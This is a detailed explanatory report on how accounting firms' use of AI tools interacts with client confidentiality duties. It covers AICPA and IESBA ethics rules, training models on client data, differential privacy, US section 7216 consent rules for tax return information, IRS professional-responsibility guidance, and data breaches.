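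AI built into accounting software needs a different check, because the firm may have signed its contract years before the software company brought in a model provider, one the firm has never assessed. An American firm should find out whether the original confidentiality terms extend to that provider, and an Australian firm should check whether the client's permission is broad enough to include it. A policy that only bans pasting client data into chatbots would not cover data shared this way.

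### Whether clients must be told

A firm that does not need consent may still need to tell the client. The AICPA Code covers this in a separate interpretation, 1.150.040. Before disclosing confidential information to a third-party service provider, an accountant should tell the client, preferably in writing, that the firm may use one. If the client objects, the accountant should either keep the provider out of the work or decline the engagement. This applies even if the firm has an excellent contract with its AI provider. The AICPA once took the opposite view. Miller and Anderson, then two of its senior officers, wrote that practitioners alone could decide whether to tell clients about outside providers.

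The interpretation requires notice of a provider but not of AI specifically, so a sentence saying that the firm may use outside service providers would arguably satisfy it. The scope of the exemption for administrative support is less clear. It covers software hosting, so it probably covers the program that stores the bakery's ledger. An AI service that categorizes the transactions is harder to call administrative, because the AICPA's definition of a provider's help includes bookkeeping and even data entry. Notice takes only one sentence in a letter, so there is little reason to rely on the exemption.

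J. Michael Reese's Journal of Accountancy column, *Should I disclose my use of gen AI to clients?*, presents the position differently. Reese, a risk consultant at CNA, the insurance group that underwrites the AICPA's liability program, reports that no specific federal law or professional standard requires American accountants to disclose their use of generative AI, although states including California and Utah have passed some disclosure requirements. This is consistent with the AICPA interpretation only if "specific" means specific to AI. Someone who read Reese's statement alone could wrongly conclude that a firm may send ledgers to an AI vendor without telling anyone.

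Reese nevertheless recommends telling clients voluntarily. A client who learns after an error that the firm used AI may see the firm's silence as deliberate deception, and a plaintiff's lawyer could argue that the firm misrepresented its competence. CNA has an interest in avoiding claims, and the column cites no actual cases, but the reasoning is sound. It also applies to a model run on the firm's own machines, for which the AICPA interpretation requires no notice.

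Reese also doubts that a standard clause is enough when a firm seeks consent. In its 2024 opinion on generative AI, the American Bar Association told lawyers that boilerplate in an engagement letter is insufficient where informed consent is necessary. Reese suggests that accountants also explain which AI they use, how they use it and how they check the results. The Australian board is willing to accept a general authority, which is more practical for a firm with hundreds of small clients but leaves those clients less informed. A bakery owner who signs a clause about "third parties" is unlikely to think of an AI company storing the staff's wage data.

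Elsewhere the duty to tell clients is weaker. IESBA requires accountants, where appropriate, to make clients aware of the limitations of their work, and CCAB's summary of the Code extends this to limitations of technology. This supports telling clients about AI when it affects how far they can rely on the result, but it does not give them a general right to know. ACCA suggests stating in the engagement letter that the firm may use AI-enabled software, and asks members to consider disclosing actual use when they deliver the work. Where AI is fundamental to the work, it may be appropriate to tell the client before starting. CCAB's draft goes further and would have accountants state clearly in the engagement letter how they use AI.

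Some clients will ask their accountant not to use AI. ACCA advises members to acknowledge the request, take specialist advice if necessary and discuss what the client objects to, since a spreadsheet package and a generative model raise different concerns. The accountant should settle this before promising anything. ACCA notes that software packages often have AI built in, so a firm that agrees to avoid AI altogether may break that promise by using its tax software.

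## Using client data to train or improve AI tools

A bakery owner who lets a bookkeeper upload the ledger to an AI tool to find duplicate payments has not agreed to let the firm keep the ledger and use it to train the tool for other clients. That use needs the client's authorization because paragraph R114.2(b) of the IESBA Code bans using confidential information for the firm's own or someone else's advantage. Running the model on the firm's own machines avoids disclosing the ledger, but the firm still needs authorization to train on it.

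### Whose advantage the data serves

One way to sort uses of client data is to imagine that the bakery is the firm's only client. The bookkeeper would still load the ledger, correct the tool's mistakes and save this year's expense categories for next year, because each step helps with the bakery's own books. The bookkeeper would have little reason to train a general model on the ledger, because that mostly benefits the firm and its other clients.

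Many uses benefit both the client and the firm. A tool trained on 500 ledgers may also do the bakery's books better, and the Code sets no threshold for how much of the benefit must go to the client. Firms can also move from one use to the other without deciding to. Thomson Reuters' *Data privacy in the age of AI* calls this "purpose limitation drift", where an organization collects data for one reason and later reuses it for another, such as training a model. This reuse can break the terms on which the client provided the data.

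Selling client data without the clients' authorization is the clearest breach, because the firm both discloses their information and profits from it. According to The Professions Cloud's *AI Companies Want to Buy Your Firm's Data* (2026), data brokers now pay accounting firms to license their records for AI training. The source is a website of guides to AI tools, and it is unclear how common such deals are.

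### How the Code came to allow training with permission

Before 2023 it was unclear whether a client could authorize training on its data at all. A working group at IESBA (2022) found that firms were increasingly training models on anonymized client data, because real data trains them best. Some of those it consulted compared this to an accountant applying lessons from one job to the next.

The comparison has some support in the rules. The IRBA version of the Code entitles an auditor who changes jobs or takes on a new client to use prior experience, but not confidential information. People can usually tell the two apart. An accountant who has worked for ten bakeries knows roughly what share of sales goes on flour, and knows not to reveal what any one bakery pays for it. A trained model stores general patterns and any specific details it has memorized in the same set of numbers, and its builders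 cannot easily tell which details it has kept. The comparison therefore holds only if the model has learned general patterns and few specific details, which a firm would have to test.

The working group had two concerns. The first was integrity. Accountants must not be associated with information that misleads by omission, and training on a client's data without disclosing it might breach that duty even if the firm had removed every name. The second was that the Code then barred using confidential information for the personal advantage of the accountant or a third party. The group took "third party" to include the firm itself, and worried that readers would think the Code prohibited training even with the client's consent. It saw a public benefit in training on real data with consent.

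In Recommendation A, the group asked IESBA to clarify whether, and on what conditions, firms may use client data for internal purposes such as training AI. It suggested prior informed consent and anonymization as conditions, and asked for guidance on how to make consent meaningful. The group gave the recommendation high priority, partly because IESBA was already revising the Code to address technology.

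The 2023 revision added the firm to those who may not benefit from confidential information under R114.2(b). It also extended the exception in R114.3 to using information as well as disclosing it, so a client can authorize either. According to Buttery, training a model on client data therefore requires proper authorization with clear boundaries around consent. However, the revision did not make anonymization a condition. Only the explanatory text covers what the firm should tell the client, and it lists matters that "might" be relevant.

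The Code's section on looking after clients' assets, such as money, does not explicitly cover their data. The working group also wanted IESBA to address this gap and classed it as a long-term priority for 2024 to 2027. IESBA has since paused further amendments, so the general duty of confidentiality is still the main guidance for firms that hold years of client data.

### What to ask the client

The explanatory text, paragraph 114.3 A3, lists four purposes for which a firm might seek authorization: training, developing products or technology, research, and benchmarking (comparing a business with its peers).

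The firm should preferably ask the bakery for permission in writing, and a short letter could cover the points the Code suggests. It could say that the firm would like to use the bakery's purchase invoices from 2024 to 2026 to develop software that sorts invoices into expense categories. It could add that the firm's own staff will do the work on the firm's computers, and that nobody who uses the software will be able to identify the bakery, its employees or its suppliers. The last promise is the hardest to keep, and the firm should not make it until it has tried to extract such details from the software.

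The letter should also cover what happens after the client leaves, because the ban on using confidential information continues. It is debatable whether a firm still "uses" an old client's invoices each time it runs a model trained on them. The client can authorize this use too, so the firm can avoid the question by asking at the start for permission to keep using the model.

A general authorization can cover "internal training purposes or quality enhancement initiatives", so the firm does not have to ask the client about each project. It is probably allowed for practical reasons. When a firm turns an old reconciliation into an exercise for its trainees, the information stays among people who already owe a duty of confidentiality, so writing to the client about every exercise would achieve little.

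It is less certain that a general authorization covers training an AI model. The paragraph lists "training" separately from developing technology, which suggests that "training" means teaching staff. It also gives technology development as an example of a purpose to explain to the client, which suggests that AI needs a specific request. However, Recommendation A described AI training as an internal purpose, and a firm could call a tool that catches more errors a quality initiative. A firm that wants to rely on a general clause should therefore at least name AI in it, so that the bakery owner knows what the clause permits and the firm doesn't have to defend its reading of "training".

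### How one client's data can reach another

Clients' main practical worry about shared tools is that a competitor might see their figures. This can happen in several ways, only one of which involves training.

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word in its training text and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce its errors. It learns to predict ordinary sentences mostly from general patterns, but it can learn an unusual string, such as an account number, only by memorizing it. If someone later types the words that came before the string, the model may reproduce it. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including people's names and phone numbers. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document. A firm that trains a model on its clients' files runs the same risk with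 a smaller and more sensitive collection.

Many firms give an existing model a search index instead of training one. The firm's software splits documents into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's instructions. If every client's files share an index, a question about one bakery's rent could bring up a rival's lease. Telling the model to ignore other clients is weak protection because the model has already received the lease. The software should instead check which files the user may see before it searches.

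An assistant's saved memory can have the same effect, because some chatbots keep notes from past conversations and add them to later ones. An accountant who discusses the bakery's planned expansion in the morning and a competitor's prices in the afternoon may get advice for the competitor that draws on the bakery's plans. The accountant can prevent this by turning memory off or keeping a separate workspace for each client.

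A vendor's promise not to train on a firm's data therefore doesn't cover the index or the memory. But client data is easier to remove from them, because the firm can delete a passage or a note. Removing one client's data from a trained model generally means retraining it without that data, and approximate methods are hard to verify.

### Removing names and adding noise

The usual safeguard is to remove names and other identifying details before training, but what remains can still point to one business, especially in a small market. If a country has one listed airport operator, a table of costs per passenger at "a listed airport operator" identifies the company. Averages can also reveal a client's figures. If a firm tells two bakeries that their average profit margin is 8%, the owner whose margin is 10% knows that the other's is 6%.

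Differential privacy offers a measurable guarantee. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. It limits how much any one record can affect a published result, by adding random noise. In its formal definition, a randomized procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

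Changing one record can therefore make no result more than e^ε times as likely. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the stronger the protection.

Suppose a firm wants to publish how many of its 40 bakery clients missed a loan repayment last year, and the true number is 7. A rival who knew about 39 of them could work out from the exact number whether the last one had missed a repayment. One client can change the count by at most 1, so the firm can meet the definition by adding random noise with an average size of 1/ε, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero.

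If ε is 0.69, e^ε is about 2, so a published answer of 8 is twice as likely if the true count is 7 as if it is 6. An answer of 6.5 is equally likely in both cases. A rival who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the bakery had missed a payment could end up no more than 33% sure of it. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε.

| ε | Most that one client can multiply a result's likelihood | Average error in the published count | Highest a 20% suspicion can rise |
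|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 10 | 22% |
| 0.69 | 2 | 1.4 | 33% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 65% |
| 5 | 148 | 0.2 | 97% |

With a true count of 7, the strongest setting makes the answer useless and the weakest barely protects anyone. Protection also weakens with each answer, because the ε values add up. Ten answers at 0.69 each could multiply the odds by about 1,000, enough to turn the 20% suspicion into near certainty.

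Developers can apply the same idea to training by capping how far any one record can move the model at each step and then adding noise to the combined change. If a record is a single ledger line, the guarantee is close to worthless for a client with 20,000 lines, so a firm that wants to protect its clients has to treat each client's whole file as one record. The noise needed to hide a whole client would probably ruin a model trained on 40 clients, but a large accounting network with tens of thousands of clients might still get a useful one. Even then the firm needs authorization, because differential privacy limits what a model can reveal about a client but does not affect who profits from the data.

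### Software terms that allow reuse

An accounting firm that never trains AI on client data may still let its software vendors do so. Gaetano (2026), in *Check your tech stack for AI training leaks*, warned accounting firms that their software's terms and conditions may let vendors access and use data as they see fit. The article cites Viral Dhimar, security chief at the consulting and accounting firm Sikich, who points to vendor agreements that allow customers' data to support AI training. According to Accounting Today's *Does your app share client data?*, Randy Johnston of the consultancy K2 said at an accounting technology conference that many vendors sell or give away client data "all the time" and that nobody knows what the buyers do with it.

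These warnings come from consultants, some of whom sell advice on the problem, and they are far from proof that a particular vendor trained a model on a particular ledger. The contractual risk is still real. A vendor that trains on client data gains an advantage as a third party under R114.2(b), and the firm made that possible by accepting the vendor's terms. The firm never had permission to use the data this way, so it could not give that permission to the vendor.

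Greenberg Traurig's *Is It Ever Okay for AI Providers to Train* notes that many AI security companies reserve the right to train on the data they collect, and that customers often benefit. A tool that has seen more attacks is better at detecting new ones. This is a good reason for a company to share its own network traffic, but a weaker reason for an accounting firm to share client ledgers, because the firm would be agreeing on behalf of people it had not asked. A firm could accept a training clause for a security tool if the contract limits training to technical data, but a tool that also scans attachments may collect payroll records.

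Firms can easily overlook product trials as a use of client data. *AI solution due diligence guide for accounting firms* (2025), from the AICPA's technology arm, CPA.com, recommends testing every product with the firm's own or anonymized data and, before uploading anything sensitive, finding out what happens to the data after the trial. The IESBA Code gives a further reason for caution, since a trial mainly benefits the firm by helping it decide what to buy. Using a made-up ledger with a few planted errors avoids the problem and is arguably a better test, because the firm knows which errors the tool should find.

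### Commercial insights from audit data

Audit firms hold especially valuable data, and a company cannot simply refuse to hand it over. UK law gives auditors a right of access to a company's books at all times. When the FRC first issued guidance on AI in audits, businesses broadly welcomed its plans to have auditors explain their use of AI. But Compliance Week's *U.K. regulator urges auditors to explain AI use in audits* reported continuing fears about how auditors might use, secure and retain corporate data.

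Suppose an accounting firm's audit tool reads every purchase a food manufacturer made and finds that the manufacturer pays 12% more for packaging than the firm's other audit clients. Selling this finding to an investor would plainly breach confidentiality. Offering the manufacturer a paid project to renegotiate its contracts is harder to judge. The manufacturer would benefit, but the firm would be using audit data to win work, so it would need authorization. The project could also threaten the firm's independence.

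Telling the manufacturer about the 12%, even for free, could disclose confidential information, because the figure comes from other clients' invoices. If the firm audits only one other food manufacturer, the figure reveals roughly what that competitor pays. Auditors have always passed on what they notice, and they would be expected to mention that a company had paid the same invoice twice. Pointing out a duplicate payment doesn't raise the same problem, because the information comes entirely from the company's own records.

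The FRC has not yet published an answer. Its March 2026 guidance mentions entering audited companies' data into cloud tools as a cybersecurity risk, but the FRC chose to "limit our attention" to risks to audit quality. The regulator is now working on the question, according to DataSnipper's *FRC's AI Guidance for Audit, Explained*, which recaps a 2026 talk by Ramana McConnon, the FRC's head of assurance technology. McConnon reportedly said the FRC is considering what happens when AI tools find commercially valuable insights about an audited company, and whether passing them on counts as a non-audit service. DataSnipper sells audit software, and its article gives the wrong year for the March guidance, so its paraphrase is only a rough guide to the FRC's thinking.

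If the FRC does treat passing on such insights as a non-audit service, the manufacturer's consent may not be enough. A client can waive its own confidentiality but not the auditor's independence, which also protects the investors and lenders who rely on the audit.

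## Tax return information and the US consent rules

An American accountant can satisfy the AICPA's interpretation on outside providers (1.700.040) by having a sound confidentiality contract with the AI vendor. If the client supplied the data for a tax return, the accountant must also comply with a federal statute that has no general exception for contracts and can carry criminal penalties.

### Why tax data has its own law

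Congress enacted section 7216 of the Internal Revenue Code in December 1971. It applies to anyone in the business of preparing income tax returns or providing related services, and to anyone who prepares a return for pay. Most people with income must file a return, so those who need help have to reveal their wages, debts and family circumstances to whomever they hire. Many paid preparers belong to no professional body that could discipline them, so ethics codes alone would not bind all of them.

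Section 7216 covers more people than those who calculate the tax. In one example from the regulations, a bank has four employees who work on returns. One collects information from customers, one prepares the returns, a secretary types them and an assistant files them electronically. All four are tax return preparers under the statute, although only one is under the Code's ordinary definition.

Under the original law, an accidental disclosure could be a crime. In 1988 Congress limited the offense to people who act knowingly or recklessly, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Internal Revenue Code*. The same act created a civil penalty, now section 6713, which does not require knowledge or recklessness. A 2019 law raised both penalties for disclosures connected with taxpayer identity theft.

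| | Section 7216 (criminal) | Section 6713 (civil) |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Knowing or reckless | None specified |
| Ordinary penalty | Fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both, plus the costs of prosecution | $250 for each disclosure or use, up to $10,000 a year |
| Penalty if linked to identity theft | Fine of up to $100,000, up to a year in prison, or both, plus the costs of prosecution | $1,000 for each disclosure or use, up to $50,000 a year |

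The civil penalty is modest for a large firm. A preparer reaches the ordinary cap after 40 disclosures, so the penalty for uploading 400 clients' returns to a chatbot is the same as for uploading 40. Enforcement also appears light. The Taxpayer Advocate Service (2021), which represents taxpayers' interests within the IRS, reported that the government "generally tolerated" breaches that were not egregious, such as careless mistakes in consent forms. It argued that officials would be more willing to tighten the rules if they could write separate regulations for the civil penalty, without also expanding what counts as a crime. A CPA or lawyer who willfully breaches the rules can also face discipline under Circular 230.

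### What counts as tax return information

The regulations define tax return information as any information that someone furnishes, in any form, for or in connection with preparing a taxpayer's return. The definition, which CustomsMobile's *Penalty for disclosure or use of tax return information* reproduces, includes information from an employer, a bank or the IRS as well as from the client. It also includes whatever the preparer derives from that information for the return, so an AI-written summary of a client's deductions is as protected as the receipts. The statute covers only income tax returns, so it doesn't protect figures that a client supplies solely for a payroll tax return, though the AICPA Code still does.

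Information is covered if the client would not have provided it except to have a return prepared, so a ledger that the bakery sends only for bookkeeping is not covered. That changes if the same firm later prepares the bakery's income tax return. In the regulations' closest example, a brokerage offers its clients tax software that fills in their returns from its own account records. The brokerage's records are not tax return information, but the copy associated with the return is. The accounting firm could therefore hold the same flour purchases in two files under different rules. It is simpler to treat both files as covered.

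The statute still applies if an accountant removes the taxpayer's name before pasting figures from a return into a chatbot, because the figures are still tax return information. The regulations cover even anonymous statistics compiled from returns, with a limited exception for certain uses.

"Use" of tax return information means referring to or relying on it as the basis for taking or permitting an action. A preparer who notices that a client qualifies for a retirement account and asks whether the client wants to contribute has used the information. "Disclosure" means making the information known "to any person in any manner whatever". Here too, data can probably be disclosed without a human reading it. The regulations authorize disclosing a client's data to another preparer for electronic processing, an authorization that would be unnecessary if machine processing did not count as disclosure.

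Under the same definition, a preparer discloses tax return information if a taxpayer clicks a link in tax software and the click transmits that information to another company. The words "in any manner whatever" also seem broad enough to include tracking code that sends a visitor's income to an advertising company in the background, without a click. The same reasoning applies to a chat assistant on a tax-filing site that forwards visitors' questions to an outside model.

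### Exceptions that might cover an AI vendor

A preparer needs the taxpayer's written consent for any disclosure or use that the law does not specifically permit. The list of exceptions in the IRS's *Permissible disclosures or uses without consent of the taxpayer* (2016) was not written with AI in mind. The Tax Adviser's *The many implications of Sec. 7216* includes disclosures to outside service providers among those that need no consent. The regulation's exception does not cover every AI vendor, though an accountant could easily read the article that way.

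The US consent rules let a preparer send tax return information to another preparer in the United States for help with a return without the client's consent, provided the help does not include "substantive determinations or advice affecting the tax liability". A substantive determination involves analyzing, interpreting or applying the law. An accountant may therefore send a client's figures to a processing company that enters them on a return and computes the tax, but needs consent to send them to another firm when asking whether the client may deduct a particular expense.

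This exception is available only if the AI vendor is itself a tax return preparer. *When Is Consent Enough?*, by the law firm Morris, Manning & Martin, explains that section 7216 expands the usual definition to include businesses that provide auxiliary services. The regulations name the developers of software used to prepare or file returns, so a company that sells AI tax software qualifies. A company that sells a general-purpose model to all kinds of businesses is harder to classify. It qualifies if it holds itself out to preparers or taxpayers as providing auxiliary services, but the regulations exclude services that relate to tax returns only incidentally. A vendor that markets a version of its model for tax work probably meets this test, but merely having accountants among its customers is probably not enough.

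A vendor that counts as a preparer can receive data more easily but faces the penalties if it misuses the data. Oddly, a vendor that does not count as a preparer can receive data only with consent, but may be beyond the reach of section 7216 once it has the data.

Another exception covers contractors who program, maintain, repair, test or help procure equipment or software used to prepare returns. They may receive only what they need for the job, and the preparer must ensure that every individual who will receive the information gets written notice of sections 6713 and 7216 and their penalties. In one example in the regulations, a firm sent client data to its software provider for testing but gave the provider's employee no notice. The disclosure was unlawful, even though the employee used the data only for quality checks.

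The contractor exception would suit an engineer who needs real returns to repair a firm's AI tool. It fits everyday use poorly, because an accountant who asks a chatbot about a return is not having software repaired or tested. The notice would also be hard to arrange with a large vendor, whose authorized staff may change every week. A contract could require the vendor to notify these staff, but the accountant would still have to make sure it did.

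Accountants who prepare a client's return may also use the information for other accounting work for that client. In the normal course of that work, they may make it available to third parties "including stockholders, management, suppliers, or lenders", unless the client objects. A firm might argue that its AI vendor is one of these third parties. I doubt this would succeed, because the listed examples are people who deal with the client, and the vendor deals only with the accountant.

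### What a valid consent contains

Where no exception applies, the accountant needs a signed consent before uploading anything. Under the rules reproduced in LegalFix's *Disclosure or use permitted only with the taxpayer's consent*, it must:

- name the preparer and the taxpayer
- state the purpose of the disclosure and, in most cases, the specific recipient
- specify the information that the preparer will disclose
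- carry the taxpayer's signature and the date

The bakery's owner might sign a consent form that lets the firm send a 2026 wage statement to a named AI company, whose software would copy the figures into the owner's return. If the firm's software supplier later switched to another company's model, a consent that named only the first company would not cover the second. A consent lasts one year unless it specifies another period. It cannot be retroactive, so a partner who discovers that a trainee pasted a return into a chatbot last week cannot repair the breach by getting a signature today.

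Individuals who file Form 1040, the personal income tax return, get extra protection. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2013-14* (2013) sets the format and content of their consents, including electronic signatures. One document may authorize several disclosures or several uses, but not both disclosures and uses. A firm that wanted to upload the owner's return to a vendor and also train its own model on it would need two signed documents.

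Companies and other taxpayers who do not file Form 1040 can consent in an engagement letter. Their consent can sometimes describe a class of recipients without naming each one, but only if the recipients are businesses that the taxpayer or its affiliate engages. An AI vendor normally works for the accountant, so the firm should name it in the consent.

The consent must also be voluntary. A preparer generally cannot make signing a condition of doing the work, because that invalidates the consent. The exception is consent to share information with another preparer who will help with the return. A firm can therefore insist on AI tax software whose maker counts as a preparer, but probably cannot insist on a general chatbot. This rule is in tension with the AICPA Code, which lets a firm decline an engagement if the client objects to an outside provider. The firm may still lawfully decline the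 work outright, but it cannot rely on a consent that the client signed to avoid being turned away.

Firms that use AI to search returns for sales opportunities face further limits. A preparer who wants to use return data to sell something unrelated to tax preparation, such as a mortgage or life insurance, must list each type of product in the consent. The preparer cannot ask for this consent after giving the client the finished return to sign, or ask again for a similar purpose once the client has refused.

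### Sending data abroad

The exceptions for colleagues in the same firm and for other preparers apply only within the United States. An accountant in Ohio needs the client's consent to send a return to a colleague in the firm's Indian office. If a taxpayer first gives the information to a preparer abroad, that preparer's colleagues there can work on it without the taxpayer's consent, but a US office that received it would need consent to send it abroad again.

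Letting someone abroad view tax return information remotely also counts as disclosing it abroad. In the regulations' example, a firm keeps a client's information on a server in the United States and lets a foreign contractor view it on screen but not download or print it. The firm still needs consent. An AI vendor would raise the same problem if it stored everything in Virginia but let support staff in another country open flagged conversations.

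The regulations do not address tax return information that a machine abroad processes without anyone looking at it. They refer to the recipient's location, so it is unclear how they apply when an American company runs its model in an Irish data center. A firm can avoid the question with a contract that requires processing and staff access to stay in the United States.

A US preparer must mask an individual client's Social Security number before sending information to a preparer abroad, even if the client has consented to the transfer. The preparer may send the number unmasked only if data protection safeguards meet IRS standards and the preparer confirms them when asking for consent. Wage statements usually show the number, so uploading an unaltered one to a foreign vendor could break the law even with a signed consent form.

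### Two tax documents in four tools

Suppose the bakery's owner hires an accountant to prepare a Form 1040 and sends two documents. One is a Form W-2, the annual wage statement, from a part-time teaching job. The other is a Schedule K-1, which reports a partner's share of a partnership's results. It shows the owner's $12,000 share of a flour mill's loss. The accountant wants an AI tool to copy the wages into the return and advise how much of the loss the owner can deduct this year. The deductible amount depends on legal limits, including limits based on how much the owner has at stake in the mill and how actively the owner helps run it.

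| Tool | Copying the wages | Advising on the loss | Legal question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chatbot | Consent needed | Consent needed | Does it matter whether the vendor trains on the data? |
| Business account | Consent is the safer course | Consent needed | Is a general AI vendor a tax return preparer? |
| AI inside tax software | No consent if the data stays in the US | Consent probably needed | When does computing become interpreting the law? |
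| Model on the firm's own US machines | No consent | No consent | Can the firm reuse the data? |

The Accounting Today opinion article *AI, due diligence and the new IRS* warns that putting identifiable client data into a general-purpose AI platform may trigger both penalties if the terms let the vendor train on it. Under the regulations, though, the wage statement is disclosed as soon as it becomes known to an outsider, whether or not the vendor trains on it. Switching off training therefore does not bring a consumer chatbot within an exception, but it does remove one use of the data that is unrelated to the owner's return.

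A business account with strict privacy terms is the hardest case because it satisfies the AICPA interpretation, but the accountant may still need the client's consent. Whether the accountant can upload the W-2 without consent depends on whether the vendor is a preparer. Even if the vendor is a preparer, no exception covers the K-1 question, because the accountant is asking for advice about the law.

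The maker of the firm's tax software is clearly a preparer, so copying the wages fits the exception. If the software sends the W-2 to another company's model, the software maker needs an exception for that disclosure as well. The K-1 question may need consent even though the software only drafts an answer and the accountant decides, because the regulations cover "advice" as well as determinations. In the regulations' example, an accountant needs consent just to ask another firm about a business expense.

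Tax software has applied legal limits to figures for decades, and the regulations allow the recipient to compute the tax electronically. A program that applies a fixed formula to the $12,000 therefore probably does not require consent. A language model that determines from the partnership agreement that the owner took an active part in the mill is interpreting the law. Products that do both are hard to classify, and accountants may not be able to tell which method produced a given answer.

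If the firm runs the model on its own machines in the United States, no outsider receives the documents, and staff may use them to prepare the return. Training the model on the K-1 to benefit other clients would be a separate use and require consent. The regulations allow some sharing between colleagues. In one example, an accountant preparing an executive's return learns of apparent kickbacks from a supplier and tells a colleague who audits the executive's employer. This is lawful because the information is relevant to the audit and necessary to do it properly. A firm-wide search tool that shows every client's return to every auditor would go well beyond that.

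### The IRS's first guidance on AI in tax practice

On June 24, 2026, the IRS's Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR) published Alert 2026-19, which sets out introductory guidelines for using AI responsibly in federal tax work. The alert adds no new rules. It applies Circular 230, which covers lawyers, CPAs and others who practice before the IRS, a smaller group than section 7216 covers. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Professional Responsibility in the Age of Generative AI* quotes the alert at length. That account was prepared with NotebookLM, Google's AI research tool, but its substance matches the law firm Foster Garvey's *The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility Weighs In on the Proper Use* (2026).

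Section 10.22 requires practitioners to exercise due diligence over the accuracy of returns and of what they tell the Treasury and clients. OPR expects them to review everything AI produces before it reaches a client or the IRS, and to verify its facts, citations and calculations. It notes that courts have fined professionals for fabricated citations, entered default judgments and made referrals to state bars. It also cites Deloitte Australia's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with invented sources.

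Section 10.27 of Circular 230 bans "unconscionable" fees. According to OPR, billing for time that nobody spent, or billing twice for AI-assisted work, may break this rule, depending on the facts. OPR also says firms should pass on savings from AI openly and disclose, in general or specific terms, what the AI did. An accountant who once needed six hours for a research memo and now needs one clearly should not bill for six. Fixed fees are less clear, because a firm that charges $2,000 for every such memo makes no claim about hours. Keeping the savings may give the client poor value without being unconscionable, so OPR's advice on savings seems to go further than the regulation.

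Under Section 10.35, on competence, practitioners must understand the technology they use as well as the law. This includes how an AI system generates its content, where bias or errors might arise, and whether the output is suitable for an IRS matter.

Under **Section 10.36**, whoever oversees a firm's tax practice must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm has adequate procedures. For AI, OPR lists staff training, rules for handling data, checks on accuracy and vetting of outside tools. A supervisor who fails in this duty through willfulness, recklessness or gross incompetence can face discipline, even if someone else misused the tool.

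Section 10.37 requires written advice to rest on reasonable assumptions and bars practitioners from relying on statements when doing so would be unreasonable. OPR treats AI text as a starting point that the practitioner must check independently. Relying on it may be unreasonable if its logic or sources are unclear. This standard is demanding for language models because their reasoning is hard to inspect, but a practitioner can meet it by confirming the conclusion from the statute and cases, without explaining how the model reached it.

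Under section 10.51(a)(15), willfully disclosing or using tax return information without authority is grounds for discipline. OPR reminds practitioners of sections 6713 and 7216. It tells them to handle client data only with "secure, enterprise-approved AI" that has strong confidentiality safeguards, and never to upload sensitive data to unsecured sites.

An accountant who follows the alert's last piece of advice and buys a business account may still need the client's consent, because Section 7216 has no exception for secure vendors. Neither published account reports that OPR explained what "enterprise-approved" means, when an AI vendor counts as a preparer, or whether an AI answer can be a substantive determination. *OPR Guidance on Use of AI in Tax Practice* (Stromsem, 2026) describes the guidance as broad and general, partly because the technology is still changing. Syracuse Law Review's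 *Can Your Tax Advisor Use AI?* takes the alert to mean that the existing rules already provide the framework. That reading holds fairly well for checking work, but less well for consent, where the categories come from an era of processing companies and software repairs.

The IRS is stricter with its own staff. According to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the IRS prohibits employees from putting sensitive taxpayer data into generative AI tools or using them for binding determinations. The AICPA (2026) stressed to its members that OPR is not forbidding practitioners to use AI. The IRS's list of OPR alerts, which runs to number 2026-25, includes no later alert with a title about AI. According to Journal of Accountancy's *IRS outlines AI risks, Circular 230 duties for tax practitioners*, OPR is due to merge with the office that registers paid preparers,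 so a new body may have to settle these questions.

### Keeping the data secure

A client's consent permits the disclosure, but the accountant must still protect the data. The AICPA's tax standards, which are separate from its code of conduct, require members to make reasonable efforts to safeguard taxpayer data, including data they store or send electronically. The standards' section on reliance on tools requires accountants to exercise their own professional judgment when they use tax software.

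The Safeguards Rule of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is legally binding. It implements a 1999 financial privacy act and treats businesses that prepare tax returns as financial institutions. They must have a written information security program and take steps to ensure that their service providers also protect customer information. An AI vendor that handles clients' data for the firm almost certainly counts as a service provider. The rule protects individuals who obtain services for personal, family or household purposes, so it covers the bakery owner's Form 1040 but not the company's own return. Firms must comply with both this rule and section 7216.

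OPR discussed the rule in Alert 2026-22, the IRS's *How to Be a Careful WISP(er)* (2026). A WISP is a written information security plan, for which the IRS publishes a 28-page guide and template aimed at small practices. The alert doesn't mention AI, but its advice applies easily to AI tools. It recommends collecting only the personal information needed for the work, keeping it no longer than necessary, limiting access to people who need it and vetting contractors. For the owner's W-2, this could mean masking the Social Security number before the upload, deleting the file from the tool after filing and listing the AI vendor in the plan.

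A firm without a plan risks FTC enforcement, problems with its malpractice insurance and, if the failure is willful, discipline under Circular 230. Clients cannot sue under the 1999 act itself, but they may be able to sue for negligence under state law. In the Equifax data breach litigation, a federal court in Georgia accepted that a violation of the Safeguards Rule could support such a claim.

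## How client data escapes after it has been properly shared

A firm can lose control of a client's data even if it obtains the client's consent, signs a sound contract with its AI vendor and follows its written security plan. Thieves may steal a copy from the firm or a supplier. A court may order the vendor to keep chats that the firm has deleted. The client may lose the legal right to keep tax advice private, and an AI agent may send a file to the wrong person.

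### Breaches at the firm or a supplier

The best-documented thefts of client data from large accounting firms did not come through AI tools, but they are relevant because an AI vendor is another supplier that holds copies of the data.

In May 2023 a criminal group called Cl0p exploited a flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software program that many organizations use to send large files. The attack affected more than 2,500 organizations and 67 million people, according to Cohen Milstein, a law firm that represents victims. One of those organizations was EY, which held personal data about Bank of America's customers because it provided the bank with tax, consulting and advisory services. The attack did not affect the bank's own systems. Going Concern (2023), an accounting news site, published EY's letter to those customers, which listed card numbers and Social Security numbers among the data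 the thieves may have taken.

The theft ran from 27 to 31 May, and EY learned of the flaw from Progress on 31 May. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices*, EY reported that the breach affected 30,210 people and notified them on 9 August, 70 days after learning of the flaw.

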